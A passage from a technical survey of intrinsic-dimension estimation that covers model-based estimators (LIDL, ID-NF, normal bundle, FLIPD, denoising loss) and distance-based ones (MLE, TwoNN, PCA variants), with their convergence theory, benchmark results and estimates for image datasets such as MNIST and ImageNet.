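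The estimate is sensitive to error because it is a small difference between two large numbers. An error of 1% in a slope of $-2{,}972$ is about 30, so the estimate for the plane would be about 70 or 130 instead of 100. Between two noise scales that differ by a factor of two, the log density changes by 2,060, and an error of 0.69 in that change shifts the estimate by one dimension. A constant error shared by all the models would not change the slope, but the models are trained separately, so their errors can differ. In a test by Tempczyk and colleagues on data with 1,000 true dimensions in a 2,000-dimensional space, the better of two types of flow overestimated the dimension by 11%.

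The LIDL paper tested the method on high-dimensional data with 11 noise scales between 0.025 and 0.1, and found that training more models within the same range lowered the error. The user's main choice is the range, because LIDL ignores directions in which the data vary much less than the noise scale $\sigma$. As a rule of thumb, the paper recommends a noise scale at least ten times the standard deviation of any measurement noise that the user wants to ignore.

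### Stretching factors in a normalizing flow

Horvat and Pfister (2022), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimensionality using Normalizing Flows*, also train flows at several noise scales. Instead of the density, their method, ID-NF, uses how much the flow stretches space in each direction as it maps the data to the Gaussian. These amounts are the singular values of the flow's Jacobian, the matrix of its partial derivatives.

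If the data have standard deviation $a_i$ along direction $i$, the flow must scale that direction by $1/\sqrt{a_i^2 + \sigma^2}$ to give it a standard deviation of 1. In directions off the manifold, $a_i$ is close to zero, so the factor is about $1/\sigma$ and falls as soon as the noise grows. Along the manifold, the factor hardly changes until the noise is as wide as the data. Horvat and Pfister fit a curve of this form to each singular value and record the noise scale at which it starts to decline. They estimate the dimension as the number of singular values that start to decline only at larger noise scales.

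For images, Horvat and Pfister count a decline as late if it begins after the noise scale reaches 0.68 of the pixel range, where about half the pixels would saturate. This requires only three flows, one with very little noise, one with noise at that level and one with much more. Calculating the Jacobian's singular values still takes a lot of computation, and they report that the estimate is sensitive to the number of flows, the number of images averaged and the noise cut-off.

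Unlike LIDL, this method does not need the flow to learn the density exactly, but the stretching near one image depends on the whole dataset. Tempczyk, Garncarek and colleagues (2025), in *A Wiener Process Perspective on Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation Methods*, illustrate this with 10,000 points drawn from a standard Gaussian, which a flow can leave unchanged. If another 10,000 points centred at 100 are added, the flow has to stretch and squeeze space to turn both clusters into one Gaussian, so its Jacobian changes near the original points even though the data there are the same. LIDL uses the slope of the log density at a point, which depends only on nearby data.

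A simpler version, from *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024), needs only one flow. The flow runs in the opposite direction, from the Gaussian to the data, and squeezes off-manifold directions almost to nothing. The method estimates the dimension as the number of singular values above a threshold, which it sets from the training data.

### The normal bundle estimator

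Flows must be invertible, which limits the shapes they can represent and makes them unstable on data close to a low-dimensional manifold. *Diffusion Models Encode the Intrinsic Dimension of Data Manifolds* (Stanczuk, Batzolis and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with a single diffusion model and used the direction of the score instead of the density. In the plane example, every score vector is a multiple of the displacement $y$, so the score vectors span the 2,972 directions perpendicular to the plane, and counting these directions gives $D - d$. The estimator is named after the normal bundle, the collection of all perpendicular directions at all points of a manifold.

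The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose an image $x$ and a small noise scale, and draw $4D$ noisy copies of the image.
2. Use the diffusion model to compute the score at each noisy copy.
3. Stack the $4D$ score vectors as the columns of a matrix and take its singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions and measures how far the columns extend along each.
4. Sort the singular values from largest to smallest and find the largest drop between neighbours. The number of values after the drop is the dimension.

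The plane example also shows why the method needs so many copies. With 12,288 copies, and the scores multiplied by $\sigma$, the 2,972 non-zero singular values lie between about 56 and 165 according to random matrix theory. The other 100 are exactly zero, so the drop is easy to find. With 3,072 copies, the non-zero values would range from about 0.9 to 110, and the drop to zero would be too small to stand out.

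Stanczuk and colleagues prove that, for a point near a compact manifold, the score's direction converges to the direction toward the nearest point on the manifold as the noise goes to zero. At any positive noise scale, the score also has a small component along the manifold, because data are denser in some places than in others. This component enlarges some of the singular values that should vanish, so the method may count a direction along the manifold as perpendicular to it and return too low a dimension. Curvature causes a separate error because the perpendicular directions differ from one noisy copy to another.

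They therefore repeat the procedure at several randomly chosen images and report the highest estimate. This is reasonable if the images lie on a single manifold and so share one dimension, but if the dimension varies across the dataset, the highest estimate applies only to the most complex images.

Martinez, Tang and Lin (2026), in *A Deep Generative Approach to Stratified Learning*, look for the largest ratio between neighbouring singular values instead of the largest difference. They prove that this method finds the correct dimensions as the sample grows, even when the data lie on several manifolds that cross.

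### FLIPD

A diffusion model handles every noise scale with one network, so LIDL does not need a separate model for each. *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) also removes the line fit, with an estimator called FLIPD that calculates the slope at a single noise scale directly from the score.

The calculation rests on the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how a probability density changes as random motion spreads it out. For plain Gaussian noise it reduces to the heat equation,

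$$\frac{\partial p_\sigma}{\partial \sigma} = \sigma\,\Delta p_\sigma,$$

where $\Delta$ is the Laplacian, the sum of the second derivatives over all coordinates. Dividing both sides by $p_\sigma$ turns the left side into the derivative of $\log p_\sigma$. On the right, $\Delta p_\sigma / p_\sigma$ equals $\mathrm{tr}(\nabla s_\sigma) + \lVert s_\sigma\rVert^2$, where $\nabla s_\sigma$ is the Jacobian of the score and the trace, $\mathrm{tr}$, is the sum of its diagonal entries. Multiplying by $\sigma$ gives

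$$\frac{\partial \log p_\sigma}{\partial \log\sigma} = \sigma^2\left(\mathrm{tr}(\nabla s_\sigma) + \lVert s_\sigma\rVert^2\right).$$

The left side is the slope that LIDL estimates by fitting a line. Adding $D$ gives the estimator:

$$\mathrm{FLIPD}(x) = D + \sigma^2\left(\mathrm{tr}(\nabla s_\sigma(x)) + \lVert s_\sigma(x)\rVert^2\right).$$

For the plane, the score is $s_\sigma = -y/\sigma^2$, which is zero at $y = 0$. Its Jacobian has diagonal entries of $-1/\sigma^2$ for the 2,972 directions perpendicular to the plane and zero for the 100 directions along it. FLIPD at a point on the plane is therefore $3{,}072 - 2{,}972 = 100$. Many diffusion models also shrink the data while adding noise. For these models, Kamkari and colleagues derive a version of the formula that evaluates the score at the shrunken image.

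Computing the trace exactly takes one Jacobian-vector product for each of the $D$ coordinates. Kamkari and colleagues instead use Hutchinson's estimator, which averages $v^\top(\nabla s_\sigma)v$ over random vectors $v$ with independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1, and takes one product per vector. They used 50 vectors for small images and one for the image generator Stable Diffusion. On the plane, the estimate from one vector with Gaussian entries has a standard deviation of 77 dimensions, and averaging over 50 vectors reduces this to 11. If the entries are random signs, $+1$ or $-1$, and the plane lies at a random angle to the coordinate axes, the standard deviation is only about 14 for one vector and 2 for 50.

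The only other setting is the noise scale. Learned scores become numerically unstable as the noise approaches zero, so the smallest possible value is a poor choice. On synthetic data, Kamkari and colleagues computed FLIPD at 50 noise levels and used an algorithm to find the "knee" where the estimates level off. This failed with the convolutional networks they needed for more complex images, so they set the noise level by hand for those.

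Another weakness of FLIPD is that it evaluates the network at the clean image $x$, although the network was trained only on noisy images. In the plane example, a noisy point's squared distance from the plane is a sum of 2,972 squared Gaussian variables, so the distance is about $54.5\sigma$ and almost never differs from that by more than $2\sigma$. A point on the plane is therefore unlike anything in the training data at that noise scale. The trace also requires accurate derivatives of the score, but the training loss measures only the score's accuracy.

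*Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* (2026) uses the same Jacobian, which is the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the log density. On the plane, its eigenvalues are $-1/\sigma^2$ in the perpendicular directions and 0 in the directions along it. FLIPD sums all the eigenvalues, so small errors in thousands of perpendicular directions accumulate. The newer method applies a filter that suppresses the strongly negative eigenvalues and counts those near zero. Plotting the filter over the eigenvalues shows whether its cutoff falls in a real gap between the two groups. The method still depends on the quality of the score, and its author knows of no rigorous way to check that a trained network has the right eigenvalues on complex real data.

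### The denoising loss

Yeats, Jacobson and colleagues (2025), in *A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension*, estimate the dimension without derivatives. They use the quantity that a diffusion model minimises in training, the average squared error in its prediction of the noise:

$$L(x) = \mathrm{E}_\varepsilon\,\lVert \varepsilon - \hat\varepsilon(x + \sigma\varepsilon)\rVert^2,$$

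where $\hat\varepsilon$ is the network's prediction. This error cannot fall to zero, and the smallest value it can reach is the dimension.

For the plane, the noise has 3,072 components. An ideal network predicts the 2,972 components perpendicular to the plane without error, because together they are exactly the noisy point's displacement from the plane. Since the data fill the plane evenly, the noisy point gives no information about how the noise moved it along the plane. The best prediction for each of those 100 components is therefore their average, zero. Each has variance 1, so the expected squared error is 100.

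On a curved manifold, the result holds when the noise scale is small compared with the radius of curvature and with the distance over which the density changes. Yeats and colleagues prove that the average loss over the data is then at least $d$ plus a term for the manifold's thickness. They also prove that if the manifold has no thickness, an ideal network's loss is exactly $d$ at every point. Real networks are imperfect, so the average estimate tends to be too high.

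Yeats and colleagues average the loss over eight random draws of the noise. On the plane, the squared error from one draw has a standard deviation of about 14, and averaging eight draws reduces this to 5. The normal bundle estimator would need thousands of draws for the same image. Yeats and colleagues explain the difference by considering a matrix of the prediction errors $\varepsilon - \hat\varepsilon$ instead of the scores. The errors lie along the manifold, so one could find its dimension by counting the non-zero eigenvalues of the matrix of their average products, but this takes at least as many draws as there are dimensions. The denoising loss is the sum of these eigenvalues, and a sum can be accurate after a few draws.

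The loss is also less sensitive than FLIPD to some kinds of network error. If the network predicts the perpendicular noise at 99% of its true size, the trace in FLIPD is 1% too small, and the estimate for the plane rises from 100 to 130. The denoising loss rises by only $0.01^2 \times 2{,}972$, or 0.3. But errors of 10% in the perpendicular components would add 30 dimensions to the loss. In the tests by Yeats and colleagues on data of known dimension, the denoising loss had a lower average error than FLIPD with both network types and at all three noise scales.

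### Cost and settings

The table gives the work needed to estimate the dimension at one image with $D$ coordinates. For the small colour images, $D = 3{,}072$, so the normal bundle estimator needs 12,288 evaluations of the network.

| Method | Models to train | Work per image | Main settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIDL | One for each noise scale | One density evaluation per model | Range and number of noise scales |
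| ID-NF | At least three flows | Jacobian and its singular values for each flow | Noise scales, cut-off, number of images averaged |
| Normal bundle | One diffusion model | $4D$ network evaluations and a decomposition of a $D \times 4D$ matrix | Noise scale, number of noisy copies |
| FLIPD | One diffusion model | 1 to 50 products with the Jacobian | Noise scale, number of random vectors |
| Denoising loss | One diffusion model | 8 network evaluations | Noise scale, number of noise draws |

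Kamkari and colleagues timed two of these methods on the same networks. On small colour images, FLIPD took 0.13 seconds per image and the normal bundle estimator took 10.8 seconds. On Stable Diffusion, which works on a compressed version of each image with 16,384 coordinates, FLIPD took 0.2 seconds per image. The normal bundle estimator took 2.5 hours per image to collect its scores, not counting the time to decompose a matrix with 16,384 rows and 65,536 columns.

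The denoising loss needs no derivatives, so it uses less memory than FLIPD. Yeats and colleagues also found it more consistent on networks whose weights had been rounded to save space. The last three methods in the table can use an existing diffusion model, so the user doesn't have to train one.

### Convergence

LIDL's theorem does not by itself justify FLIPD. The theorem bounds the remainder in the log density as the noise shrinks, but a bounded quantity can still have a large slope. For example, $\sin(\log\sigma)$ stays between $-1$ and $1$, yet its slope against $\log\sigma$ keeps swinging between $-1$ and $1$ however small $\sigma$ becomes. Fitting a line over a wide range of noise scales would average out these swings, but FLIPD measures the slope at a single scale.

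Kamkari and colleagues proved that FLIPD converges to the true dimension on flat manifolds and conjectured that the same holds on curved ones. *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models* (Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem, 2025) proved the conjecture for any smooth manifold if the density is continuous and positive at the point and the data do not spread too widely. The proof also covers a union of manifolds of different dimensions separated by a gap. Where manifolds cross, the LIDL theorem still applies, and the slope gives the lowest of their dimensions.

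Leung and colleagues proved a second version in which the noise is uniform within a ball instead of Gaussian. The noisy density at $x$ is then proportional to the probability that a data point falls in the ball around $x$, divided by the ball's volume, so the slope measures how fast that probability grows with the radius. Model-based estimators and neighbour counts therefore converge to the same number on a smooth manifold. They disagree on real data because of the scale of measurement, the limited sample and errors in the network.

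These theorems assume a perfect score and noise that shrinks to zero. For a flat manifold at a positive noise scale, Tempczyk, Garncarek and colleagues derived the exact error that an uneven density causes in the slope. For a 100-dimensional Gaussian cloud with noise one-tenth as wide, their formula gives an estimate of 99 at the centre, almost exactly 100 at a typical distance from it, and 103 at twice that distance. *Minimax Rate for Diffusion-Guided Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation based on Fokker-Planck Equation* (Seo, Jeong and Kim, 2026) proves that on smooth curved manifolds the error is at most a constant times $\sigma^2$, so halving the noise cuts the bound to a quarter.

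They also asked how accurately $n$ data points can determine the value that FLIPD would have with a perfect score. The answer is a minimax rate, the smallest worst-case error that any method can achieve. Over smooth densities on a $d$-dimensional manifold, the mean squared error is of order $1/(n\sigma^d)$. The product $n\sigma^d$ is roughly the number of data points within distance $\sigma$ of a given point. A simple formula reaches this rate:

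$$\hat d_\sigma(x) = \frac{\sum_i \lVert X_i - x\rVert^2\,K_i}{\sigma^2\sum_i K_i}, \qquad K_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert X_i - x\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $X_1, \ldots, X_n$ are the data points and the result is capped at $D+1$. It is the average squared distance from $x$ to the data, in units of $\sigma^2$, with nearby points weighted more heavily. On a densely filled plane this average equals $d$.

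The rate holds only for noise scales above $n^{-1/(2\alpha+d)}$, where $\alpha > 2$ measures the smoothness of the density. With $d = 100$, $\alpha = 3$ and 50,000 images, the noise scale must be above 0.90, in units comparable to the overall width of the data. Reaching a scale of 0.1 would take $10^{106}$ images. The theory therefore does not guarantee this rate for datasets of ordinary size if their dimension is near 100.

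Seo and colleagues show that the formula, before the cap, gives exactly the value FLIPD returns when the score perfectly minimises the denoising loss on the training set. If $x$ is a training image and the noise is much smaller than the distance to the nearest other training image, only $x$ has any weight and the estimate is 0, the dimension of a finite set of points. A diffusion model gives a positive dimension at such noise scales only because it fits the training set imperfectly and smooths over the gaps between images. The amount of smoothing depends on the network's design, which may be why Kamkari and colleagues found that FLIPD's values for images change with the architecture.

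## Testing an estimator on data of known dimension

Researchers test an estimator by running it on artificial data whose dimension they know. Distance-based estimators are fairly accurate up to about ten dimensions. Above that they underestimate the dimension, and the error grows as the dimension rises. Schulte and Rügamer tested the MLE estimator and TwoNN on points drawn uniformly from balls of increasing dimension, using 20 datasets of 5,000 points for each dimension. Both estimates fell further below the true value as the dimension rose, and changing the number of neighbours in the MLE estimator did not remove the bias.

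### Why distance-based estimators return low values

Suppose $N$ points fill a $d$-dimensional ball of radius 1 evenly. A smaller ball of radius $r$ around the centre has a share $r^d$ of the volume, so it contains $N r^d$ points on average. This number reaches one at

$$r = N^{-1/d},$$

which is roughly the distance from the centre to its nearest neighbour. With 60,000 points, the size of the MNIST training set, the distance is 0.43 for $d = 13$ and 0.93 for $d = 150$. In 150 dimensions, then, even the smallest neighbourhood stretches almost to the edge of the data. To bring the nearest neighbour within 0.1 of the centre would take $10^{13}$ points in 13 dimensions and $10^{150}$ in 150.

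The error comes from the edge of the ball, not from the distance to neighbours alone. Around the centre, the number of points within distance $r$ grows as $r^d$ all the way to the edge, as the estimators assume. But hardly any points are near the centre. In 150 dimensions, half of them lie in the outer 0.5% of the radius. A neighbourhood around one of these points soon extends into empty space, so it gains points more slowly than $r^d$, and the estimated dimension is too low.

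A sphere has no edge, but its curvature has the same effect, and there the size of the error follows from a short calculation. On a $d$-dimensional sphere of radius 1, the straight-line distance $r$ between two random points has a density proportional to

$$r^{d-1}\left(1 - \frac{r^2}{4}\right)^{(d-2)/2}.$$

The estimators assume only the factor $r^{d-1}$. The other factor is close to 1 at short distances and shrinks at longer ones. Differentiating the logarithm of the density shows that neighbours at distance $r$ suggest a dimension of about

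$$d - (d-2)\,\frac{r^2}{4 - r^2}.$$

The formula gives almost exactly $d$ at $r = 0.1$, but its value is about 7% too low at $r = 0.5$ and a third too low at $r = 1$. With about 12,600 points on a 50-dimensional sphere, a typical point's nearest neighbour is at distance 1, where the formula gives 34. Ten times as many points would reduce that distance only to 0.94 and raise the value to about 36.

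The ambient dimension has almost no effect on the estimates. When Schulte and Rügamer fixed the true dimension at 50 and varied the number of coordinates, the two estimates hardly changed. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux found the same for eight estimators on a five-dimensional sphere in spaces of 6 to 50 dimensions. Placing a flat or curved set in a larger space without bending it further doesn't change the distances between its points.

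### The Eckmann–Ruelle limit

Eckmann and Ruelle (1992), in *Fundamental limitations for estimating dimensions and Lyapunov exponents in dynamical systems*, set a limit on the correlation dimension that a finite sample can yield. Suppose the count of close pairs behind that estimate has to be reliable down to a small fraction $\rho$ of the largest distance in the data. There are about $N^2/2$ pairs, of which a share of about $\rho^d$ lies within that range. At least one pair must be that close, so, ignoring the factor of 2,

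$$d \le \frac{2\log N}{\log(1/\rho)}.$$

With $\rho = 0.1$, the limit is 8 for 10,000 points, 9.6 for 60,000 and 12.2 for 1.28 million. A dimension of 13 would need about 3 million points, and a dimension of 100 would need $10^{50}$.

The experiments in the review *Estimating fractal dimensions* (2021) were roughly consistent with this limit. The review also cites a stricter rule, under which the required number of points grows with the dimension $d$ like $10^{2+0.4d}$. For $d = 7$ that is 63,095 points, which the review considers too high a requirement given its own results. It reports that even 500 points can give a useful lower bound on the correlation dimension.

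Under this limit, no existing dataset is large enough for pair counts at short distances to give a dimension of 100. However, the limit depends on the choice of $\rho$. At $\rho = 0.5$, it rises to 32 for 60,000 points, but the estimate then uses distances at which curvature and edges matter. Other distance-based methods can exceed the limit. In one test by Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, the MLE estimator returned 14.6 from 2,000 points with a true dimension of 20, although the limit for that many points at $\rho = 0.1$ is 6.6.

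Methods that use more than pair counts can also get past the Eckmann–Ruelle limit. On a flat patch, PCA can find the dimension from little more than $d$ points because it uses their positions. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux also cite a theorem by Kim and colleagues (2019) that, on manifolds of bounded curvature, the best possible method's chance of getting the dimension wrong falls exponentially as the sample grows. The theorem does not give the number of points needed for a 100-dimensional dataset, but it shows that the Eckmann–Ruelle limit applies to one method and not to dimension estimation in general.

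### Spheres, squares and blobs

Stanczuk and colleagues compared their normal bundle estimator, which uses a diffusion model, with older methods on several artificial datasets. Two were spheres placed at random angles in 100-dimensional space, and another was a curve that winds through all 100 dimensions. They also generated images of squares and images of Gaussian blobs, with 10, 20 or 100 independent parameters. The table gives most of their results. The MLE estimates use five neighbours, and the linear PCA method chooses the number of axes automatically.

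| Dataset | True dimension | Normal bundle | ID-NF | MLE | Local PCA | Linear PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 10 | 11 | 11 | 9.6 | 11 | 11 |
| Sphere | 50 | 51 | 51 | 35.5 | 51 | 51 |
| Winding curve | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 32 | 98 |
| Squares | 20 | 22 | 19.5 | 15.0 | 20 | 20 |
| Squares | 100 | 100 | 94.2 | 37.7 | 78 | 99 |
| Blobs | 20 | 21 | 17.8 | 16.3 | 20 | 264 |
| Blobs | 100 | 98 | 56.3 | 39.7 | 18 | 985 |

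With 20 neighbours instead of five, the MLE estimates for the 50-dimensional sphere, the 100 squares and the 100 blobs were 34.0, 34.4 and 35.3. With either setting, MLE returned 34 to 40 for all three datasets, so a user could not tell from the estimate alone whether the true dimension was 50 or 100. Curvature cannot explain the result for the squares, because those images lie in a flat subspace, which is also why linear PCA estimates their dimension correctly.

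The blob images do not lie in a low-dimensional flat subspace, and linear PCA overestimated their dimension about tenfold. ID-NF, which uses normalizing flows, gave an estimate of 56 for the 100 blobs, so using a generative model does not guarantee a good estimate either. The normal bundle estimator was the only method to come close on every row of the table. Its results for the 100 blobs were less clear-cut than they appear there, because the singular values dropped less abruptly and the estimates varied more from image to image.

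Stanczuk and colleagues say they chose to report the highest of several estimates because this gave the best results. Because they knew the true dimensions of these datasets, the table is a somewhat easier test than a new dataset would be. They also tried their method on a union of two spheres in 100 dimensions, one 10-dimensional with radius 1 and the other 30-dimensional with radius 0.25. It returned 10 at a point on the first sphere and 31 at a point on the second.

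### A benchmark with mixed results

Yeats and colleagues tested the denoising loss and FLIPD on five manifolds, with only 2,000 points from each. They trained a transformer and a simpler multilayer perceptron, and evaluated both methods with each network at three noise scales, for a total of 12 model-based settings. For comparison, they ran MLE, TwoNN and expected simplex skewness, which uses the shapes of triangles, with neighbourhoods of 50 and 100 points. The table shows the mean absolute error across points for four of the manifolds, with the range over the settings tried.

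| Method | 16-dimensional sphere | 128-dimensional HyperTwinPeaks | 32-dimensional Clifford torus | 32-dimensional "Nonlinear" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE | 3.2–3.9 | 79–85 | 3.2–3.5 | 11.7–13.6 |
| TwoNN | 3.5–4.0 | 78–83 | 3.1–4.5 | 11.9–12.7 |
| Simplex skewness | 0.3–0.5 | 2.5–7.1 | 29.7–30.9 | 1.3–1.4 |
| Denoising loss, transformer | 2.0–2.6 | 0.5–4.5 | 4.2–17.5 | 2.2–12.5 |
| Denoising loss, perceptron | 2.1 | 0.4–0.7 | 28.8–28.9 | 3.4–10.7 |
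| FLIPD, transformer | 0.7–1.9 | 1.1–1.9 | 3.3–20.2 | 12.9–26.5 |
| FLIPD, perceptron | 0.7–1.2 | 1.3–7.7 | 30.5–33.0 | 7.3–19.7 |

HyperTwinPeaks is a bent 128-dimensional sheet in 256-dimensional space. MLE and TwoNN underestimated its dimension by about 80, so their typical estimates were 43 to 50. Every model-based setting came within 8 of the true dimension.

The ranking reversed on the Clifford torus, where MLE with 100 neighbours had an error of 3.24, lower than any of the 12 model-based settings. The closest was FLIPD with the transformer at the largest noise scale, at 3.30. With the perceptron, both FLIPD and the denoising loss had errors of about 30 at every noise scale, so the choice of network mattered more here than the choice between the two methods.

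MLE's success on the torus was probably luck. A Clifford torus made from 32 circles has dimension 32 but spans 64 flat dimensions, and the distances between random points on it follow nearly the same distribution as on a 63-dimensional sphere. With 2,000 points, MLE would return about 30 for that sphere as well, because the shortage of points roughly halves the estimate. MLE therefore cannot distinguish the two shapes, and its error on the torus is small only because the torus's true dimension happens to be close to 30.

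Yeats and colleagues also report an average error over all five manifolds of 3.2 for the best model-based setting and at least 20 for MLE. Most of that gap comes from HyperTwinPeaks. Without it, MLE with 50 neighbours averages 5.5, better than nine of the 12 model-based settings. The evidence for generative models is therefore strong in high dimensions but weak at 16 or 32.

In a separate test on spheres of up to 512 dimensions, the denoising loss and FLIPD had low errors up to 256 dimensions. At 512, only the denoising loss still had a low error, and simplex skewness was off by about 90.

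### Uneven data, curvature and noise

Most of these tests use evenly spread points, but real data are denser in some places than in others. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux ran eight estimators on 18 manifolds, with 100 random datasets for each setting. They drew the points first evenly, then with coordinates from a skewed Beta distribution, which crowds the points into part of the manifold. The table shows the average estimates for balls of 10 and 20 dimensions with 2,000 points. CA-PCA is a newer form of local PCA that corrects the variances for curvature.

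| Estimator | 10 dimensions, even | 10 dimensions, uneven | 20 dimensions, even | 20 dimensions, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE | 8.4 | 6.0 | 14.6 | 6.0 |
| TwoNN | 9.0 | 6.6 | 16.2 | 6.5 |
| DANCo | 10.0 | 7.0 | 20.0 | 7.0 |
| Local PCA | 10.0 | 6.6 | 19.0 | 6.5 |
| CA-PCA | 9.9 | 9.2 | 19.8 | 13.8 |

On the uneven data, the first four estimators each gave values for 10 and 20 dimensions that differed by no more than 0.1. DANCo and local PCA had been nearly perfect on the even data. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux suggest that neighbourhoods in sparse regions include distant points, which dominate the variance and lower the PCA estimates. CA-PCA did better, but its estimate for the 20-dimensional ball worsened with more data, falling from 18.3 with 500 points to 13.8 with 2,000.

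Changing the curvature of a five-dimensional sphere by varying its radius from 0.01 to 100 barely changed any of the eight estimates, because 100 neighbours out of 1,000 points cover the same share of the sphere at any radius. Curvature that bends a surface into many extra dimensions causes larger errors when points are scarce. On a three-dimensional surface that bends through six dimensions, local PCA returned 5.8 with 500 points and 3.1 with 2,000. TwoNN, which uses the smallest neighbourhoods, returned 3.0 or 3.1 both times.

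Noise raises the estimates, and it raised them most for the estimators that were most accurate on clean data. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every coordinate of a five-dimensional sphere of radius 1 in ten-dimensional space. With 2,000 points, the MLE estimate rose from 4.9 to 6.2, TwoNN from 5.0 to 7.8 and CA-PCA from 5.0 to 9.8. DANCo returned 10.0, the ambient dimension. TwoNN was less accurate with 2,000 noisy points than with 500, when it had returned 7.0, because its neighbourhoods had shrunk towards the size of the noise.

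Noise can also make a biased estimator look accurate. On a 20-dimensional sphere with 2,000 points, MLE returned 15.1 for clean data and 19.0 for noisy data. The noisy estimate is closer to 20 only because the noise raises it, which offsets the underestimate caused by having too few points.

### Images with three known parameters

Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux report the following estimates for the 698 face images from the Isomap tests, whose true dimension is 3.

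| Estimator | Estimate |
|---|---|
| TwoNN | 3.49 |
| DANCo | 4.00 |
| MLE | 4.34 |
| Local PCA | 10.05 |
| CA-PCA | 25.71 |

The DANCo figure comes from earlier studies that used its faster variant. When Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux ran the basic version on real datasets, it often returned values close to the ambient dimension.

CA-PCA was among the best methods on the artificial manifolds, which had at most 40 coordinates. The faces have 4,096, and many small variances along the extra axes add up, so a method that does well on spheres and balls may fail on images. The distance-based estimates, in contrast, are only slightly too high. In three dimensions, 698 points are plenty, since the spacing between neighbors is roughly $698^{-1/3} \approx 0.11$ of the width of the data. Good results on the faces are therefore no evidence that a distance-based method would work on image datasets of intrinsic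 dimension 50 or 100.

An estimator can also be tested on data of unknown dimension if the dimension of one dataset is known not to exceed that of another. A Lipschitz network cannot raise the dimension of its input, so a reliable estimator should not return rising values from one layer to the next. Schulte and Rügamer ran TwoNN on the internal activations of standard image classifiers, using 500 images from each of seven ImageNet categories, and the estimates rose in the early layers of nearly every network.

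This result also weakens the common defence that underestimates are lower bounds and can still be compared with one another. Such comparisons are valid only if the bias is consistent, and here the estimates rose when the true dimension could not. An estimator could pass this test and still be wrong, since a wrong estimate can also stay level or fall.

### A test for a particular estimate

Benchmarks seldom match the size of the dataset at hand, so it is worth running a simulation for each measurement. DANCo and the estimator of Ong and colleagues already have such simulations built in. Pope and colleagues tested theirs on images from a generator with a limited number of inputs. The same check works for any estimator:

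1. Estimate the dimension of the real data, and note the sample size, the number of neighbours and any removal of near-copies.
2. Simulate several datasets of the same size at the estimated dimension, and more at higher dimensions.
3. Run the estimator on each with the same settings, and plot the values it returns against the true dimensions.
4. Find every true dimension at which the estimator returns about the same value as it did for the real data.

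If a dataset's estimate is 13 and simulated 13-dimensional data give an estimate of 12, the true dimension is probably above 13, but simulations at higher dimensions are needed to show by how much. If the estimates level off as the simulated dimension rises, as they did for MLE between 50 and 100 in the results of Stanczuk and colleagues, the dataset's estimate gives only a minimum for its true dimension.

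The shape of the simulated data can matter as much as its dimension. With 60,000 points spread evenly over a sphere, the formula above implies that a distance-based estimate of 13 corresponds to a true dimension of about 14. For a 150-dimensional sphere, the estimate would be 65 to 75. If MNIST has a dimension near 150, a shortage of points on an evenly covered sphere cannot explain why distance-based methods estimate about 13. Unevenness might, since the uneven 20-dimensional balls gave an estimate of 6. Ong and colleagues calibrated with the Gaussian because it gave the best results, and they note that other distributions may give different constants. A careful user would simulate several shapes, including uneven and noisy ones, and report the full range of dimensions that fit.

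Testing a model-based estimator on simulated data requires training a new network for each simulated dimension. The simulated images, such as the blobs, need as many pixels as the real ones, and the network must be of the same kind and trained on the same number of images. The noise scale must also match the one used for the real data, because changing it reduced the transformer's error on the torus from 17.5 to 4.2 in the benchmark of Yeats and colleagues.

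## Measuring image datasets from distances

The best-known estimates for image datasets come from Pope and colleagues, who measured seven standard datasets in 2021. They treated each image as its raw pixel values and applied the MLE estimator with 3, 5, 10 and 20 neighbours. For very large datasets such as ImageNet, they used a random sample of anchor images.

| Dataset | Content | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
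|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 7 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| SVHN | House numbers | 9 | 14 | 18 | 19 |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs, 100 classes | 11 | 18 | 22 | 23 |
| CelebA | Faces of celebrities | 9 | 17 | 24 | 26 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 classes | 13 | 21 | 25 | 26 |
| MS-COCO | Everyday scenes | 22 | 33 | 37 | 36 |
| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 26 | 38 | 43 | 43 |

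An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 colour pixels has 150,528 coordinates, and the highest estimate of the dataset's intrinsic dimension, 43, is less than 0.03% of that. The estimates for CIFAR-10 are 13 to 26 out of 3,072 coordinates, and those for MNIST are 7 to 13 out of 784. Researchers had long assumed that images vary in few independent directions, and the estimates in this table put the number in the tens.

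As expected, digits rank lowest and varied photographs highest. Pope and colleagues say that the ranking does not depend on $k$. This holds except that CelebA ranks below CIFAR-100 at $k=3$ and $k=5$ and above it at $k=10$ and $k=20$.

The estimates also depend on image size and the choice of classes. For their classifier experiments, Pope and colleagues resized every image to 32 by 32 pixels and drew five random pairs of classes from each dataset. Depending on $k$, the estimates were 15.4 to 21.6 for the ImageNet pairs and 11.4 to 18.3 for the CIFAR-10 pairs. CIFAR-10 images are already 32 by 32 pixels, so only the restriction to two classes could affect them, and their lowest estimate fell by about 12%, from 13 to 11.4. ImageNet's lowest estimate fell by about 40%, from 26 to 15.4.

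The larger fall could come from shrinking the photographs, which averages away fine detail. It could also come from the smaller sample, since a pair of ImageNet classes contains only about 2,600 images, compared with 1.28 million in the full dataset. Later results suggest that shrinking is the cause. Huang and colleagues ran TwoNN separately on two ImageNet classes at full resolution, with only 547 and 648 images, and got estimates of 31.3 and 36.1.

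### A test on generated images

Nobody knows the true dimension of these datasets, so Pope and colleagues tested the estimator on pictures from BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet. BigGAN turns 128 random numbers and a class label into a colour picture of 128 by 128 pixels. Fixing all but a few of the random numbers at zero limits the dimension of the pictures to at most the number left free, because the generator cannot raise the dimension of its input.

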